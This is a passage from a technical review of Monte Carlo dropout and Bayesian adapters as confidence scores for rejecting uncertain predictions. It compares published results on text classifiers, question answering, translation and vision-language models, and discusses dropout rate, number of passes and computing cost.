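A simulation can refer exactly the most uncertain 20% of any test set because it has all the images at once, but a clinic has to set a threshold before its patients arrive, so the share it refers varies with the patients. Since the entropy computed with dropout was usually lower on the Indian photographs, a threshold set on American ones would probably have referred fewer of the Indian patients, although the network made more errors on them.

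Archives also contain few of the unusable images that a working system may receive. Leibig and colleagues tested their retinal networks on 49,101 ImageNet photographs of other subjects. Dropout uncertainty was higher on average for these photographs than for the Kaggle retinal images, but the values overlapped too much to identify the photographs reliably. An autoencoder trained on the network's internal features separated the two groups much better, which suggests that a clinic should check whether an image is a usable retinal photograph before relying on any confidence score.

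## Experiments on text classifiers, question answering and language models

MC dropout suits BERT and its relatives, the standard text classifiers of the years after 2018, because they are trained with dropout throughout the network. On text like their training data, ranking answers by the average over dropout passes usually beats softmax response. Ranking by the variance of the passes sometimes gives a clear gain and sometimes does no better than chance. Large language models often have no dropout, and most research on Bayesian versions of them measures calibration instead of rejection. The most direct evidence on rejection in newer models comes from networks that answer questions about images, where dropout helped but learned weight distributions usually helped more.

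### Networks trained with dropout and without it

BERT is a transformer, a network whose layers alternate between combining information from different words (attention) and processing each word separately (feed-forward). Its developers trained it on a large body of text, and users fine-tune it on a labelled task. Both stages use dropout in many parts of the network. *How Certain is Your Transformer?* (Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues, 2021) reports that ELECTRA-base, a successor to BERT, has 37 dropout layers. Because these models are trained with dropout, Monte Carlo dropout needs no retraining and perturbs the network in a way it has learned to tolerate.

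Developers of large language models often omit dropout because a model that sees most of its training text only once is less likely to overfit. *Distilling What Matters* (2026), which trains a small language model on the outputs of larger ones, forces the larger models' dropout layers on, with a rate of 0.1 in attention, and computes mutual information for each token (a word or piece of a word). Forcing dropout on ensures that the passes differ even if the developers shipped the model with dropout disabled. But any random disruption to a network makes its outputs vary, and the paper does not test whether this variation identifies wrong answers, since it uses the variation to guide training.

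The variance formula for a linear unit suggests why it matters whether a network was trained with dropout. Training with dropout penalises output variance, which favours spreading each output over many units. In the earlier example with log-odds of 3, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 when 100 units contribute equally, but 0.58 when only three do. Training without dropout does not favour this spreading. Over dozens of layers in a network trained that way, the dropout passes may mostly measure how much missing units disrupt the network.

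Where dropout is applied may also matter. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) re-enables dropout in 19 transformers and varies whether it affects attention or feed-forward layers, a factor that most earlier studies did not isolate.

### Question answering on mixed sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a stretch of a given passage. Each test set had 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other collections, such as news or trivia questions. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only 18% to 48% of those from the other collections.

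All the scores ranked the same answers, which came from the ordinary pass. Two of the scores, the mean probability of an answer and the negative variance of that probability, came from thirty dropout passes. The table also includes a calibrator, a separate small model trained to predict whether an answer is right.

| Score | AURC × 100 | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
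| Softmax response | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Dropout mean | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Dropout variance | 28.13 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Calibrator without dropout | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Calibrator with dropout | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ordering | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The dropout mean closed about a fifth of the gap between softmax response and a perfect ordering. Variance was far worse than softmax response, though better than random rejection, which would score about 40. Variance may have done badly for the same reason as on ImageNet, since a passage contains many possible answers and the network's most probable answer can still have a low probability.

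Softmax response could be improved because its errors in confidence differed between sources. When it was about 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other collections. These errors would not necessarily harm the ranking within a single source, but in a mixture they place unfamiliar questions too high. The dropout mean seems to correct part of this problem.

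The calibrator matched the dropout mean with only one pass. It was a random forest that used passage length, answer length and the five highest softmax probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a collection that was neither SQuAD nor the unfamiliar part of the test set. Someone with similar labelled examples can therefore avoid the extra passes. Adding dropout features improved the calibrator further, so the passes still carried some information that the other features lacked.

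### Averaged probability across tasks

In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) ran a broader comparison with BERT on 17 datasets. The tasks were question answering, detecting duplicate sentences, and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They averaged the predictions of 30 dropout passes. Each cell below gives AURC multiplied by 100, first for softmax response and then for dropout.

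| Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets | Adversarial datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicates) | 2.00 / 1.80 | 31.72 / 23.61 | 60.90 / 62.52 |
| MRPC (duplicates) | 6.13 / 5.35 | 40.46 / 38.21 | 63.88 / 65.62 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 6.71 / 6.00 | 46.73 / 44.35 | 33.69 / 33.05 |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.78 / 2.47 | 23.34 / 23.81 | 32.40 / 32.47 |
| MNLI (inference) | 5.47 / 4.92 | 16.48 / 16.18 | 28.39 / 29.18 |
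| DNLI (inference) | 7.36 / 6.69 | 53.59 / 53.67 | 51.85 / 53.24 |

Varshney and colleagues describe the improvement on familiar data as very small, and conclude that no method consistently and considerably outperforms softmax response. This somewhat understates the benefit of dropout, which beat softmax response on all six familiar test sets and lowered the average selective risk by 9% to 13%. The average gain of 0.28 they quote for the inference datasets matches their ten-pass version, while the 30-pass version gained 0.51. These figures combine accuracy and ranking, so some of the improvement may come from better answers.

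On other datasets, the gain was large only for the network trained on QQP, and dropout did slightly worse in two of the six comparisons. It did worse in five of six on adversarial datasets, which contain examples designed to make shortcuts fail, such as sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to the poor accuracy of the individual passes. A related reason may be that the network still relies on a shortcut from training under nearly every dropout mask, so the passes agree on the wrong answer.

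A calibrator again did well where it could learn a pattern from labelled data. On DNLI it reached an AURC of 3.88, far below dropout's 6.69. It could use the predicted label, and the network was right on 94% of the pairs where it predicted that one sentence followed from the other, but on only 76% of those it predicted to be neutral. Dropout passes don't directly measure such differences in reliability between labels.

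### Variance and the choice of layers

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, used only the negative variance of the predicted class's probability, computed from ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.01. They compared it with softmax response on four networks and three language tasks, one with two test sets. The predictions were the same for both scores. Softmax response had the better AURC in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was BERT-large on one MNLI test set, where variance was better by less than 1%.

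Their AURC values appear to be sums over the test examples. Dividing them by the size of the MNLI test set gives an average selective risk of about 5.3% for BERT-base with softmax response and 6.5% with variance. For ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, the figures are 4.8% and 9.4%. For the fourth network, an LSTM (an older design that reads text word by word), ranking answers by variance gave an average risk of about 37% on QNLI and 36% on MNLI, no better than its error rates without rejection.

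This poor result reflects the configuration more than dropout in general. A dropout rate of 0.01 switches off one unit in a hundred, and ten passes give a noisy estimate of the resulting small variance. However, Xin and colleagues found that variance was a worse rejection score at higher dropout rates, and that it needed at least 20 passes to come close to softmax response.

Shelmanov and colleagues obtained the opposite result with 20 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. They fine-tuned ELECTRA on three two-class tasks and measured failure AUROC, where 100 is a perfect ordering. Softmax response scored 79.7 on sentiment, 78.6 on paraphrases and 78.7 on grammar. The table shows how many points each dropout score gained or lost relative to softmax response.

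| Active dropout layers | Score | Sentiment | Paraphrases | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Averaged probability | +3.2 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| All | Variance | +4.7 | +7.2 | +2.9 |
| All | Mutual information | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Last only | Averaged probability | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Last only | Variance | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Last only | Mutual information | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 |

Every score beat softmax response on every task when dropout was used in all layers, but every score did worse than softmax response when dropout was used only in the last layer. Last-layer dropout cannot reveal unreliable text features, because all the passes share the same features. Some of the image experiments with unfavourable results also used dropout only in the last layer, so those results may not apply to networks with dropout throughout.

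Mutual information did best on two of the three tasks, unlike in most image studies. The training sets were small (only 2% of the data for the sentiment task), so uncertainty about the weights may have caused an unusually large share of the errors. The evidence for this ordering is weak because the differences between the three scores were within about one standard deviation across runs, and the paraphrase validation set has only about 400 pairs.

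Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, also activated every dropout layer and found that none of the three scores was consistently best. They report areas under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. On the paraphrases, variance scored 14.0 and averaged probability 14.4. On the grammar task, variance scored 44.4 and averaged probability 43.0. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Averaged probability was slightly better when the task was to label the names in a text, scoring 15.8 for whole sentences against 16.1 for variance.

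Both groups also tried to improve dropout in the last layer, where each pass takes little compute, by choosing masks whose active units are not redundant. They sampled the masks from a determinantal point process, in which the probability of a set of active units $S$ is proportional to $\det C_S$, where $C_S$ contains the correlations between the units' outputs. The determinant is 1 for two uncorrelated units and $1-0.9^2=0.19$ for two units with a correlation of 0.9, so the process picks the correlated pair about a fifth as often.

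Shelmanov and colleagues found that, with these masks, averaged probability beat softmax response by 3.2 points on sentiment, the same gain as from ordinary dropout in all layers. The masks gave no gain on paraphrases and a loss of 0.4 points on grammar. Vazhentsev and colleagues added a second step to make the masks differ more. With this method and ordinary training, their best result on paraphrases was still 21.8, much worse than the 14.0 from dropout in all layers.

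Vazhentsev and colleagues had more success with a score that needs only one forward pass. It uses the Mahalanobis distance between an input's features and the nearest class in the training data. This distance accounts for how widely the features vary in each direction and, unlike dropout variance, depends directly on where the training data lie. They also constrained the weights of the classification layer, which helps preserve distances between inputs. The combined method gave the best results on most of their datasets and sometimes beat approaches that need many passes.

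Texts from a class the network has never seen are a harder test for dropout. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020) removed one class from training and measured how strongly each score correlated with whether a text came from that class. They used convolutional networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 and ten passes. On Reuters news, the correlation strength was 0.64 for the entropy of the ordinary pass, 0.57 for the predictive entropy of the dropout passes and 0.003 for their variance. The dropout passes raised the network's average top probability, which made new topics harder to recognise.

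### Translation

A translation system chooses its output token by token, so one confidence score has to summarise many predictions. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the translation. Fomicheva and colleagues (2020) tested such scores for quality estimation, the task of predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation. They computed the average log-probability over several passes with dropout switched on, and found that the mean over passes agreed better with human ratings than the score from a single pass without dropout. The variance over passes predicted the ratings less well.

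They also generated a new translation under each mask and measured how similar the translations were. If a sentence's translations are much the same every time, the system can probably handle that sentence. This score was competitive with the averaged probability, and better on some language pairs.

The benefit was clearer than in most classification studies, but it was measured differently. Correlation with ratings depends partly on how well a score separates excellent translations from decent ones, whereas selective risk with a zero-one loss depends only on whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Users of a translation system may well care about these differences in quality, but the correlation does not show how many bad translations a given threshold would reject.

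### How Bayesian adapters sample weights

Sampling every weight of a large language model is usually impractical. Most recent Bayesian methods instead sample only the weights of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition that users train while the original weights stay fixed. If $W_0$ is the original weight matrix of a layer, the adapted layer uses

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million entries, but with $r=8$ the adapter has only 16,000.

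Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compare several ways to put a distribution on these entries:

- Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of an ordinary trained adapter. It approximates the network by a linear function of the adapter weights, which turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over raw outputs. The method then samples the outputs directly.
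- BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) learns a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of $A$ by raising the variational bound. Each pass uses $W_0+B(A_\mu+A_\sigma\cdot\epsilon)$, with fresh normal noise $\epsilon$.
- ScalaBL places $r$ random numbers between the two matrices and uses $W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu+s_\sigma\cdot\epsilon)A$. In the example above, it learns 8 standard deviations, while BLoB learns 8,000.
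- TFB (Training-Free Bayesianization) adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter. A search finds the largest noise level that keeps the log loss on a chosen dataset within a small tolerance.
- Adapter dropout is MC dropout applied to the adapter, with a dropout rate of 0.1.

TFB's noise level measures how much noise the network can tolerate, so it may not match the width of a posterior. BLoB and ScalaBL learn their widths during training, but these widths still depend on the prior and on the assumption that the weights are independent. None of these methods represents uncertainty about the original weights, which hold most of the model's knowledge.

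### Calibration results and rejection results

Samplawski and colleagues tested the adapters on Qwen3 language models with multiple-choice questions. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy and calibration error on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. This model has 0.6 billion weights. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The methods that sample weights used ten samples, and the ensemble had ten adapters.

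| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 60.1% | 0.363 |
| Ordinary adapter, temperature-scaled | 60.1% | 0.084 |
| Adapter dropout | 60.8% | 0.348 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 62.3% | 0.245 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 58.3% | 0.057 |
| BLoB | 63.3% | 0.045 |
| ScalaBL | 62.8% | 0.122 |
| TFB | 60.4% | 0.224 |

Adapter dropout barely changed anything, perhaps because it disturbs only the small adapter. BLoB and Laplace-LoRA removed most of the calibration error, but temperature scaling removed more than three quarters of it without any sampling.

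That comparison shows why we can learn little about rejection from these results. Temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of the inputs when there are two classes, and usually changes it only slightly when there are four answer options. A fourfold improvement in calibration can therefore leave the same wrong answers above the threshold. For example, a classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores provide no basis for rejecting one answer before another.

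According to Samplawski and colleagues, essentially all work on Bayesian adapters since Laplace-LoRA follows the same protocol of measuring accuracy, calibration error and log loss. Their own benchmark adds the Brier score but no risk-coverage curve. Its experiment closest to a test of rejection uses heavily noised medical images, on which most of the Bayesian adapters gave their wrong answers higher predictive entropy than ordinary adapters did. But rejection requires wrong answers to have higher entropy than right ones, so a method that raised the entropy of every answer equally would look just as good in this experiment without catching more errors.

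The adapters' advantage on the uncertainty measures also depended on the amount of data. On Winogrande, a test of common sense with training sets from 160 to 10,234 examples, the Bayesian methods were better with few examples, but the results of all methods converged as the training set grew. This pattern is expected if the samples capture uncertainty that more data can remove.

Bayesian adapters can also change the answers. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), accuracy on a set of science questions was 77.7% with both ordinary adapters and adapter dropout, and 81.6% with the paper's Bayesian adapter. On engineering questions, which were further from the training data, accuracy was 37.5% with the Bayesian adapter and 41.2% with the ordinary one. An AURC comparison of these systems would therefore need to include their accuracies.

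### Rejection in models that read text and images

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) measured rejection in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*. They fine-tuned ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3, which are transformers that take an image and text together. In the first task, VQAv2, the network answers a question about a photograph by choosing from 3,129 possible answers. In the second, NLVR2, it decides whether a statement about images is true.

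The experiment compared dropout with IVON, a training method that learns a mean and a variance for every weight. IVON estimates the curvature of the loss during training and gives a weight a small variance where the curvature is high. Training with IVON takes nearly the same amount of compute as usual. The table shows the percentage of questions each system could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 1%, averaged over three training runs.

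| Network and task | Ordinary training, 1 pass | Dropout, 64 passes | IVON means, 1 pass | IVON samples, 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 10.6 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| BEiT-3 base, VQAv2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 24.7 |
| BEiT-3 large, VQAv2 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| BEiT-3 base, NLVR2 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 23.4 |
| BEiT-3 large, NLVR2 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 31.1 | 49.2 |

Dropout beat the ordinary pass in every row, with almost no change in accuracy, so most of the gain must come from better ranking. The gain appeared only at strict error limits. At a limit of 5%, dropout answered slightly fewer questions than the ordinary pass in three of the five cases.

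IVON samples did better than dropout in every row. At a limit of 0.5%, they did better in all but one case, where dropout answered 33.2% and IVON 32.9%. Some of IVON's advantage comes from the training rather than the samples. With BEiT-3 on VQAv2, a single pass with the mean weights gave more than half of the improvement over ordinary training and beat 64 dropout passes. But on NLVR2, the mean weights of the large network did much worse than ordinary training.

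The researchers chose the thresholds for these figures using the test labels, which makes the coverage look better than it would in use. When they instead chose thresholds on validation data and subtracted 100 points for each wrong answer, dropout still beat the ordinary pass in all five cases, and IVON samples still beat dropout, though once by only 0.1 points.

For IVON, Wieczorek and colleagues ranked answers by the averaged probability minus its standard deviation over the passes:

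$$\bar p(\hat y)-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[p(\hat y)]}.$$

Subtracting the standard deviation from the average ranks an answer with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.15 below one with 0.80 and 0.02. On NLVR2 with the smaller BEiT-3, this raised coverage at a 0.5% error limit from 10.6% to 15.4%. The subtraction did not systematically help with dropout, so the dropout figures use the average alone. The researchers suggest that dropout's spread was less useful because it was not learned during training. Even without the subtraction, IVON samples beat dropout at the 1% limit in all five cases.

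### Sampling weights and sampling answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its weights are fixed, because each token can be drawn at random from the probabilities the model produces. Some uncertainty scores rely on this variation, including semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. They sample several answers from one fixed model, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups.

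Suppose four sampled answers to a question about the capital of France are "Paris", "It is Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "Lyon". Their entropy is 1.39 if each counts as a different text, but 0.56 if they are grouped by meaning, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The second figure is more relevant to rejection because different wordings of the same answer do not indicate an error.

Sampling answers from a text classifier with fixed weights adds no information, because the softmax already gives the probability of every class. A model that generates free text has too many possible answers to list, so sampling is a practical way to estimate how its probability is spread over meanings. In both cases, the probabilities come from a single setting of the weights.

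Two extreme cases show how measuring semantic entropy over a single model's repeated answers differs from sampling weights. In the first, every plausible setting of the weights gives two answers a probability of one half each. Repeated answers from a single model vary, but the probabilities are the same under every setting. In the second, half of the settings give one answer a probability of one, and the other half give the other answer a probability of one. A single model then repeats the same answer every time, so semantic entropy is zero, and only sampling the weights can reveal that the averaged probability of each answer is 0.5.

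Samplawski and colleagues draw the same distinction, describing methods based on a model's outputs as often effective but unable to probe uncertainty about its parameters. Sampling answers is practical because it works through an ordinary text interface, while dropout and Bayesian adapters need access to the model's internals.

A system can also combine the two kinds of sampling by drawing new weights for each answer, as Fomicheva and colleagues did when they produced a translation under each dropout mask. Entropy over the meanings of these answers would estimate total uncertainty. Whether using this entropy to reject answers would catch more errors than using semantic entropy from a fixed model depends on the quality of the weight samples. Accuracy and calibration scores for Bayesian adapters are not enough to determine whether it would.

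## Measurements of dropout rate, number of passes and cost

Most of the experiments described so far used one dropout rate and one number of passes. Studies that vary these settings suggest the rate hardly matters when dropout acts only on the last layer, but it can matter a lot when researchers retrain the network at each rate and test it on degraded images. An averaged probability usually settles within 10 to 30 passes, while a variance may need 100 or more. The extra computing often costs little compared with an error, but it is harder to establish whether the passes prevent any errors.

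### How the rate affects the ranking

The variance of a linear unit under dropout contains the factor $p/(1-p)$, which is the same for every input and rises ninefold as the dropout rate $p$ goes from 0.1 to 0.5. So if dropout is applied only to the inputs of the last linear layer and the weights stay fixed, ranking by the variance of the log-odds gives the same order at any rate.

Changing the dropout rate can change a ranking by averaged probability. In the earlier two-class example, softmax response ranked input E above input F, but averaged probability ranked it below (0.73 against 0.78), because E's log-odds had a variance of 20 and F's only 1. If those variances came from a rate of 0.5, a rate of 0.1 would reduce them to 2.2 and 0.11. The averaged probabilities would then be 0.90 and 0.81, and the system would reject F first. As the rate approaches zero, averaged probability approaches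 softmax response, so the rate controls how far the ranking can depart from the one given by a single ordinary pass.

Dropout in earlier layers has less predictable effects, because the noise passes through nonlinear units and combines with the noise from later masks. Changing the rate at prediction time is also a different experiment from retraining at a new rate. A network trained at a higher rate learns different weights, which may spread each output over more units and offset part of the increase in variance.

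### Retraining at each rate

In *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition*, Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network at each of five dropout rates to read characters on synthetic Czech number plates. They widened the networks with higher dropout rates so that roughly the same number of weights stayed active. The training images were small but legible, and the test images had added noise or blur.

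They ranked the characters by the standard deviation over the passes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong characters. They used equal numbers of right and wrong characters, so a useless score would give an area of about 0.5. The table shows results on badly degraded images, with 5 passes and then 50. A larger area is better.

| Degradation | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.3 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.5 |
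|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white specks | 0.623 / 0.609 | 0.603 / 0.565 | 0.558 / 0.517 | 0.517 / 0.462 | 0.540 / 0.533 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.648 / 0.624 | 0.604 / 0.580 | 0.559 / 0.527 | 0.511 / 0.455 | 0.597 / 0.589 |
| Horizontal blur | 0.581 / 0.581 | 0.615 / 0.608 | 0.615 / 0.585 | 0.553 / 0.502 | 0.498 / 0.464 |
| Vertical blur | 0.716 / 0.748 | 0.689 / 0.716 | 0.712 / 0.747 | 0.690 / 0.731 | 0.519 / 0.497 |

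Low dropout rates were generally better for finding errors, but accuracy was often higher at higher rates. With vertical blur and five passes, accuracy rose from 37% at a rate of 0.1 to 55% at 0.4, then fell to 17% at 0.5. These accuracy figures include milder degradation. Someone who tuned the rate for accuracy would have picked 0.4 and got a worse error detector. The study has no risk-coverage curves, so it is unclear which rate gives the lowest selective risk.

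On real photographs of Chinese license plates, the dropout rate made almost no difference. The detection score stayed between 0.993 and 0.995 for rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and every network read at least 99.8% of the characters correctly. Schirrmacher and colleagues did not rank the characters by softmax response, so their study does not show whether the passes were worthwhile at any dropout rate.

Other studies that retrained their networks found different best dropout rates. *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (2020) reports the best performance at 0.1 and a significant drop at 0.4. In *Using uncertainty estimation to reduce false positives in liver lesion detection* (2021), the networks produced fewer false alarms as the rate rose from 0 to 0.5, and training became unstable above 0.5. The paper suggests regularisation as one reason for the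 improvement, and regularisation would also improve the results of a single ordinary pass.

Many researchers choose the dropout rate based on calibration. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, tried nine rates from 0.2 to 0.6 in a network that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans and predicts their grade and two genetic markers. They chose 0.25 as the best compromise between calibration and accuracy, and measured error detection only at that rate.

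A dropout rate chosen for calibration may be wrong for rejection. Njieutcheu Tassi (2024), in *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, compared dropout, ensembles and combinations of the two on four datasets. Averaging the raw outputs instead of the probabilities and weakening regularisation both improved calibration but made it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who has measured calibration on labelled data can compute AURC from the same passes with almost no extra computation.

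A single dropout rate is easy to search for, but a separate rate for every layer is harder. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that search algorithms typically handle only a few parameters. Concrete Dropout avoids the search by learning the rates, but it optimizes them for the variational bound rather than for rejection.

### Changing the rate after training

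Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, give one of the few tables of rejection quality at several dropout rates. They sorted news articles into 20 classes with a small convolutional network on top of BERT's output, and applied dropout only at the last layer. They measured macro F1, the average over classes of a score that accounts for both missed articles and false alarms.

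For dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5, the F1 score was between 0.859 and 0.860 with no rejection, and between 0.948 and 0.950 after the least certain 40% were rejected. The difference of 0.002 after rejection amounts to about five articles out of 2,400. The nearly constant score without rejection suggests that the same trained weights were used for every rate.

This stability is only weak evidence that the choice of dropout rate matters little. Shelmanov and colleagues found that last-layer dropout did worse than softmax response, while dropout in all layers did not. If last-layer passes contribute little, changing their dropout rate cannot make much difference.

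Raising the dropout rate at prediction time eventually makes the predictions less accurate. *Defensive Perception* (2023) tested a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. Dropout added less than 1% error at rates up to 0.4 and about 1% at 0.6, but the error rose to 0.34 at a rate of 0.9.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025) describes a similar test on a network that reconstructs particle tracks. The network was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, and the researchers varied the rate at prediction time from 0.05 to 0.95. Below 0.3, the uncertainty at a given average score kept the same order of magnitude, so they concluded that the choice of rate does not matter. For a linear unit, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.3 nearly triples the standard deviation, which would still count as the same order of magnitude. The test also does not show whether the ranking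 changed.

Users can add dropout at test time to a network trained without it. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) argues that prediction error then grows quickly with the dropout rate, because training has not made the network robust to missing units. The paper proposes rescaling the resulting uncertainty. If the rescaling multiplies every variance by the same constant, it can correct the size of the variances but does not change their ranking.

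### How many passes are enough

The score from $T$ passes is an estimate of what infinitely many passes would give. If the probability has a standard deviation of $s$ over the passes, the typical errors are

$$\text{error of an average}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt T},\qquad \text{relative error of a variance}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{T-1}}.$$

With $s=0.2$, an averaged probability is off by about 0.063 with 10 passes and 0.02 with 100. The second formula, which assumes roughly normal outputs, gives the errors of 47% for 10 passes and 14% for 100 mentioned earlier. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 200 passes.

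The effect of these errors on rejection depends on how often they swap two inputs in the ranking. Suppose one input has an averaged probability of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and another has 0.80 and 0.12. With ten passes, ranking by averaged probability puts them in the wrong order about 2% of the time, and ranking by variance about 30%. With 100 passes, ranking by variance still gets the order wrong about 4% of the time.

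Very low dropout rates make the variance estimate even noisier. If an output depends on three units and the rate is 0.01, there is a 74% chance that ten passes never drop any of them, and the estimated variance is then exactly zero. Xin and colleagues used this rate with ten passes, and ties at zero may partly explain why variance did so badly in their experiments.

Measurements on averages mostly agree with the formula. In Holm and colleagues' news experiment, the F1 score without rejection was 0.821 with one pass, 0.862 with 10, 0.859 with 50 and 0.857 with 1,000, so the differences after the tenth pass look like chance. Grefsrud and colleagues used 200 passes and saw no significant change with 50 or 500. In the point-cloud study, extra passes helped most at high dropout rates, where the spread is larger.

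Stopping at ten passes can still give worse results than running more. In Varshney and colleagues' tests on language inference, the average gain over softmax response nearly doubled when they went from 10 passes to 30. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), which estimates the relative positions of a vehicle's sensors, found that the quality of the uncertainty intervals improved clearly between 5 and 25 passes and more slowly after that. The number of passes mattered more than the dropout rate in that study.

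A common way to choose $T$ is to plot the average uncertainty over a test set and stop where the curve flattens. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues chose 30 passes this way because the averages levelled off at about 20 to 30. But the curve would flatten there however noisy the individual scores were, because a variance computed from $T$ passes is on average $(T-1)/T$ of its limit, which is 90% at 10 passes and 97% at 30. Averaging over many patients also cancels random errors that would still affect a ranking. A better check is to score the same inputs twice with fresh dropout masks and count how many cross the rejection threshold between runs.

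More passes can also make error detection worse. In the number-plate experiment, increasing the passes from 5 to 50 improved accuracy at every dropout rate and for every kind of degradation, but the detection score fell in 15 of the 20 cases and rose in 4. Schirrmacher and colleagues suggest that the extra passes corrected some characters but left them highly uncertain, which raised the typical uncertainty of correct answers.

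Another likely reason is that on some badly degraded images, the wrong characters had lower standard deviations than the right ones. In those cases, estimating the standard deviation more precisely makes the score more consistently misleading, as the value of 0.455 for Gaussian noise at a rate of 0.4 suggests.

### Computing time, memory and training

If dropout acts throughout the network, $T$ passes take $T$ times the arithmetic of one. If it acts only near the end, the program can run the early layers once, store their output and repeat only the rest. Let $a$ be the share of an ordinary pass that it has to repeat. The total cost, in ordinary passes, is

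$$(1-a)+aT.$$

When only the last layer uses dropout and that layer accounts for 1% of the computation, 100 passes take about as much computation as two ordinary passes. When dropout begins halfway through the network, ten passes take as much as 5.5 ordinary passes.

Running the passes in parallel shortens the delay if the processor has spare capacity, but it does not reduce the amount of arithmetic or energy used, and the memory for intermediate results grows with $T$. Running them one after another needs no extra memory but takes $T$ times as long as a single pass. A busy server has little spare capacity, so even parallel passes reduce the number of inputs it can handle.

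An ensemble shifts computation from prediction to training. Suppose a network trains for 200 rounds on 50,000 images, and training on one image takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Training one network then takes the equivalent of 30 million passes, and training an ensemble of five takes 120 million more. Compared with 30 dropout passes, the ensemble saves 25 passes on every later input, so it needs less computation overall after about 4.8 million inputs. It also has to store five sets of weights instead of one.

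Mosquera Rojas and colleagues compared these options on their brain scans, ranking the cases by predictive entropy. The table shows unscaled AURC for the three classification tasks; lower is better.

| System | Passes per scan | First genetic marker | Second genetic marker | Tumour grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
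| Ensemble of five with dropout | 150 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The differences are well within the uncertainty of a test set of 236 patients. On this evidence, 150 passes were little or no better than 5, although a larger test set might show a small gain.

Njieutcheu Tassi proposes averaging the features inside each member network of an ensemble instead of sampling dropout masks. This method ran more than four times as fast as an ensemble with dropout and separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, sometimes better.

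### Softmax response against cheap dropout on text

Holm and colleagues also measured the overhead and benefit of last-layer dropout on five text datasets. They stored the output of the earlier layers and ran 50 passes through the final one. Besides averaging the passes, they tried vote entropy, which counts how many passes choose each class and computes the entropy of those counts.

The table shows the time for the passes over the whole test set, then the BERT-based network's macro F1 in percent (accuracy for Amazon) after rejecting the least certain 20% of predictions.

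| Dataset | Time, one pass | Time, 50 passes | Softmax | Averaged passes | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 0.013 s | 1.09 s | 94.52 | 92.25 | 93.90 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.039 s | 1.39 s | 98.47 | 98.29 | 97.89 |
| Amazon (product ratings) | 0.407 s | 4.91 s | 82.25 | 81.37 | 81.91 |
| Wiki (missing citations) | 0.015 s | 1.11 s | 97.45 | 97.42 | 97.43 |
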